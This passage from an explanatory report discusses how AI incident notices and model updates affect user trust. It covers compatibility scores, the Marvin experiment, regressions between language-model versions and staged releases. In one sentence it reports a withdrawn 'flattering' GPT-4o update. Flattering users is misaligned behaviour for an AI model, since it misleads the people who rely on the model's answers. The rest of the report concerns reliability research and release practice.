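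Public reports often lack the details readers would need to limit their distrust to one task. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), critics say the news stories behind incident databases lack the detail developers need to avoid the same mistakes. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri, 2022) compares three databases, whose fields include the date, place, sector and companies responsible. These fields help readers find similar cases but do not give the odds that a system will fail on its next use. Collecting incident data can help build trust but does not do so automatically, according to CSET's *AI Incident Collection*.

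Showing people incidents that resemble their own use of AI would help. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) proposes linking past incidents to current deployments where somebody can still act on the risk. A hospital that received only reports about its own kind of software might become more careful with that software without turning against AI in general, though that too needs testing.

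### What to put in an incident notice

The experiments support some parts of a good notice, and the rest follows from what a user has to decide:

| What to include | What the user can do with it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The task affected, and similar tasks that still work | Be more careful with that task only | Inference; distrust spread between kinds of question when participants got no explanation |
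| How often the system failed at the task | Decide how much to check | Partly tested; stated accuracy affects how often people follow a model |
| The dates | Recheck work from that period | Inference |
| The fix, and when every user had it | Stop the extra checks at the right time | Inference; bets stayed low after the system recovered |
| How often it still fails | Avoid trusting it too much again | Partly tested; people followed the same predictions more when the researchers claimed a higher accuracy |

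Suppose the lawyer's assistant has been missing notice periods in scanned contracts. A typical incident notice might read: "We identified an issue affecting some responses and have resolved it." The lawyer cannot tell whether her work was affected, so she can only ignore the message or distrust everything the assistant produces.

A better notice would state that from 3 to 17 March, the assistant missed the notice period in about 1 in 12 scanned contracts, while typed contracts were unaffected. It would add that all users had the fix by the end of 17 March, and that the assistant had since missed the notice period in 13 of 2,000 test contracts, or about 1 in 150. If the lawyer reviewed 60 scanned contracts in those two weeks, she should expect about five mistakes and recheck all 60. In the next 60 she should expect fewer than one mistake, and might check only the contracts where a missed deadline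 would be expensive.

The rate must be per scanned contract, because a rate across all the assistant's work would make the fault look rare to the lawyers it affects most.

Often the developer won't know the failure rate when it first has to warn people. It can name the task and the dates, say that the rate is unknown, and update the notice later. It should not claim a fault is gone just because a test found no failures.

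A developer that keeps suitable records can also tell each customer which pieces of work were affected. Most people would find a list of five contracts more useful than a percentage. The notice should explain how to check the work, for instance by opening the scan at the page with the notice period, because a warning is of little use to people who cannot see the assistant's source.

People may stop reading detailed notices if they arrive every week, so developers might send direct messages only for faults that require users to do something and list the others on a public page. Some readers will also struggle to understand rates. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) examined how people with different knowledge of mathematics and machine learning trust a model's recommendations, and found no conclusive evidence on whether, or for whom, information about a model's performance was useful.

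An experiment could test whether specific notices work better than vague ones. Researchers would give some users the vague notice, some the specific one and some none. Everyone would then accept or reject a mix of right and wrong answers about scanned contracts, typed contracts and letters. A good notice should make people reject more of the wrong answers about scans without making them reject more right answers elsewhere. If each person judged one wrong answer about a scan, and the specific notice cut acceptance from 60% to 50%, the study would need about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also retest the same people several weeks after the fix to see whether those who had become more careful had relaxed.

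## Experiments on updates that improve a model and confuse its users

A lawyer whose AI assistant misreads scanned contracts learns to check the scans and trust the rest. Once the developer fixes the problem, she can stop checking them. But the update may also introduce errors in typed contracts, which she never checks. She could then miss more mistakes than before, even though the assistant is right more often.

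Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She has no reason to expect these errors, so she follows the wrong predictions.

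### The compatibility score

To measure how far an update disturbs what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

An update that introduces no new errors scores 100%, however many old errors it leaves in place.

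Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its user knows which ones. She accepts those 80 answers and does the other 20 cases herself, getting 70% of them right, so together they get 94 right. The new model is right on 90 cases, but these include only 70 of the 80 that the old model got right. Its compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%.

If the user keeps her habits, she accepts ten wrong answers and still redoes 20 cases that the model could now do, so the total falls to 84. Once she learns where the new model fails, she accepts 90 answers and does the other ten cases herself, which brings the total to 97.

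She therefore makes 10 fewer correct decisions per 100 cases than before the update until she has relearned where the model fails, and 3 more per 100 afterwards. If relearning takes 300 cases, she loses 30 correct decisions and needs another 1,000 cases to make up for them. If another update changes where the model fails before then, this one will have done her more harm than good. She will relearn only if she finds out that answers were wrong.

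### An assistant called Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on online workers, who played a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. Each worker decided whether each of 150 box-like objects was defective. They could accept Marvin's recommendation, which was right 80% of the time, or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

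A worker who accepted every answer Marvin gave would earn nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so workers could not learn to sort the objects on their own.

After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, after which Marvin might fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which also made Marvin fail on objects it had previously got right. Workers with the compatible update did better than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, while those with the incompatible update did worse.

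The payments made new errors unusually expensive. A worker who always knew when Marvin was wrong could earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the improvement was worth at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting a single wrong answer cost 16 cents. The result is a good guide to work in which missing an error is much worse than having to check for one. If the penalty for errors had been small, or workers had had longer to adjust, they might have earned more with the updated Marvin than with the original.

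### Training a model to avoid new errors

Ordinary training compares a model's answers with the correct ones and takes no account of what the previous version could do. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict whether convicts would reoffend, patients would die in hospital or borrowers would default, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data made every model more accurate, but the compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%.

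Their remedy is to add a penalty for new errors to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

L꜀ = L + λD

L is the ordinary loss. D is the same loss, counted only on cases that the old version got right, and λ is the weight on D. With λ = 0, the old version has no effect on the loss. With λ = 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts twice as much as one on any other case.

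A heavier penalty makes the new model more compatible but eventually less accurate. In the researchers' tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, and later gains reduced it more. Suppose the penalty in the earlier example produced a model that was right on 86 cases instead of 90, including all of the old 80. A user would still make 94 correct decisions per 100 while she kept her old habits, and 95.8 after relearning. Compared with using the 90-case model, she would make 1.2 fewer correct decisions per 100 in the long run but avoid losing 10 per 100 at the start.

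*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) later adapted the penalty to each user, which eased the trade-off by very different amounts for different people. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists other methods, such as capping the share of new errors, combining several models, and training the new model partly to imitate the old one. Imitation is risky after an incident because a model that imitates its predecessor everywhere also learns its mistakes, as Bansal and colleagues note. Developers can avoid this by training the new model to imitate only the old model's correct answers.

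### What language models lose between versions

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured how many correct answers open language models lost in five updates. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the new versions missed 25–29% of the questions the old versions had answered correctly (compatibility scores of 71–75%). On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they missed 2.6% to 23.6% of such questions.

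In the worst case, an update to a Mistral model raised its accuracy on a large set of math problems by 1.8 points, but the new version failed 55% of the problems that the old one had solved.

Some of these losses are due to chance. The old models answered only 28–42% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so many of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. A new version could easily miss those questions without being worse at anything.

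Researchers have to ask each question many times to separate real change from luck. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiments compared each pair of models on three tests. The average score rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in those six the updated model still did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. On 100 olympiad mathematics problems, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4, doing reliably better on 17 problems and reliably worse on six. The update would have passed a release gate based on the average score without anyone examining those six problems.

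Xu and Wu also checked what a developer would learn from asking each question once. Across the nine comparisons, 175 answers changed from right to wrong in the single runs. Only 87 of these were among the 202 reliable regressions. The single runs therefore missed more than half of the reliable regressions, and about half of the regressions they did show were unconfirmed. These rates do not describe ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' success was often uncertain.

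Whether an update is compatible also depends on who or what reads the answers. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when superficial formatting differences didn't count. A person might not notice such a change, but a program that requires an exact format would stop working.

Updates can also remove behaviour that users rely on but never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3 against requirements that were sometimes written into the prompt and sometimes left out. Performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements when they were left out, almost twice the share when they were written in. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A business can add such a requirement to its prompt only after realising that it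 relies on that behaviour.

### Testing consistency and predictability at release

Users can learn where a model fails only if it fails in a regular way. Bansal and colleagues found that people learned Marvin's failures more easily when the pattern was simple and had no randomness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) offer tests of whether an agent's behaviour is regular enough to learn in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks.

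Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. Agent A always completes the same eight of ten tasks and always fails the other two, so it scores 1. Agent B has an 80% chance of completing each task, so it scores 0.36. Users can learn which two tasks not to give A, but they can't learn from experience when to check B. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so developers need to read the score alongside accuracy.

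To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after each task how confident it was. They checked calibration (whether tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time, for example) and discrimination (whether successes get higher confidence than failures). An agent that reports 80% every time and succeeds on 80% of tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone choose which work to check.

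Overall reliability improved only slightly across models released over 24 months. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer service but not on general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. Outcome consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The customer service results come from only 26 tasks because the researchers excluded 24 that contained errors.

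Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a trial into production, and that they also use analyses of incidents to make the decision. But these tests cover one version at a time. A new agent could be as consistent as the old one yet consistently fail at different tasks. A developer that runs both versions several times on the same tasks can also measure compatibility with little extra work.

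### How small fixes add up

Developers often respond to incidents with small, frequent patches. Suppose each patch to the old model in the first example repairs two of its 20 failures and breaks one of the 80 cases it used to get right. Each patched version is almost 99% compatible with the one before it, so it would pass a release gate set at 98%. After ten patches, the model gets 90 cases right, including only 70 of the original 80. A user who has kept her habits gets 84 right, the same as after the single large update.

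A developer can catch this gradual drift by comparing each patch with the version its users learned on, as well as with the latest one. Some changes cancel out over successive updates. On Xu and Wu's knowledge test, answers to 5.0% of questions got reliably worse from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 4.4% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 4.8% got reliably worse from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps customers who skip a version, but those who adapted to GPT-5.5 may have had to change some habits back.

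Developers should still fix dangerous faults immediately and warn users about any known side effects. Fixes to tone or layout can wait and go out together in a scheduled release, so that users only have to adjust once.

Returning to an old version can also confuse users. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared versions of language models that judge whether documents answer a search query. After a successful upgrade, going back to the old version could cause substantially more regressions than the upgrade had.

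The worked example shows how this can happen. The old model correctly answers only 70 of the 90 questions the new model gets right, so the compatibility of the rollback is 78%, compared with 87.5% for the update. A user who had fully adapted to the new model would see her score fall from 97 to 77, while the score of a user who had kept her old habits would immediately return to 94. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, so few users could have adapted to it, but a rollback after six months would be harder on users.

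### Fixed versions and staged release

A business that builds on someone else's model can sometimes choose a fixed version, which the provider promises not to change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends this, along with rerunning tests after every model update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that the tests include past failures. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, want businesses to set their own release gates, because providers also change hosted models without announcing a new version. In exploratory trials, they found that tests aimed at particular risks revealed regressions that did not show up in overall scores.

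This is mostly advice, and the trials test ways of finding regressions, not whether users make better decisions. Keeping users on an unchanging model version clearly protects their habits for as long as that version is available. But the version also keeps its known faults, so customers who stay on it may miss a fix made after an incident. It also would not have helped with Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, which made answers worse without any change to the model.

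Customers also cannot stay on a fixed version forever, because providers retire old models and new ones arrive quickly. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports two or three major language model releases in 2020 and 15 to 18 in 2024.

A provider could instead keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three cases. Accuracy rose clearly in one, by 1.8 points. In the other two, the old model corrected some of the new model's errors but gave wrong answers to about as many requests that the new model would have got right.

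In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. This limits the damage from a bad update and lets the developer compare how often people accept wrong answers from each version. But everyone who gets the update still has to relearn which answers to check. During the rollout, colleagues may also use different versions without knowing it and give each other bad advice about what to check.

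### Release notes and notices

No published experiment seems to test whether release notes or staged releases help people adjust to a new language model. The nearest evidence comes from a simple computer game. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected the moves of an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the agent received an update that was meant to follow their corrections but sometimes made it play worse.

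One group got only a text notice of the update and had to accept it. The others watched the old and new versions play side by side and could reject the new one. Some saw them on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

When an update had made the agent worse across 18 boards, 73% of the people who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly, compared with 42% of those who saw the board they had corrected. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so a developer cannot test a notice by asking users whether they found it helpful.

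A typical incident notice resembles the board people had corrected, because it describes the case that failed and reports that it now works. Users may conclude that the whole system is better. Suppose the lawyer's assistant now reads scanned contracts well but misses more renewal clauses in typed ones. A notice with one example of each change would show her that she can stop checking the scanned contracts and needs to start checking the typed ones for renewal clauses.

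The game can't show how well this would work for a chatbot. Solomon and colleagues used a scoring rule that defined good play exactly to pick the most revealing board, but developers rarely have such a rule for contracts or advice. The study also can't show whether a plain notice helps people judge an update, because those who got only the text notice had no choice to make.

Release notes reach everyone but have to cover every kind of use, so most readers will find little in them about their own work. A developer that has compared both versions on the same cases could send the warning about renewal clauses only to customers who use the assistant for typed contracts.
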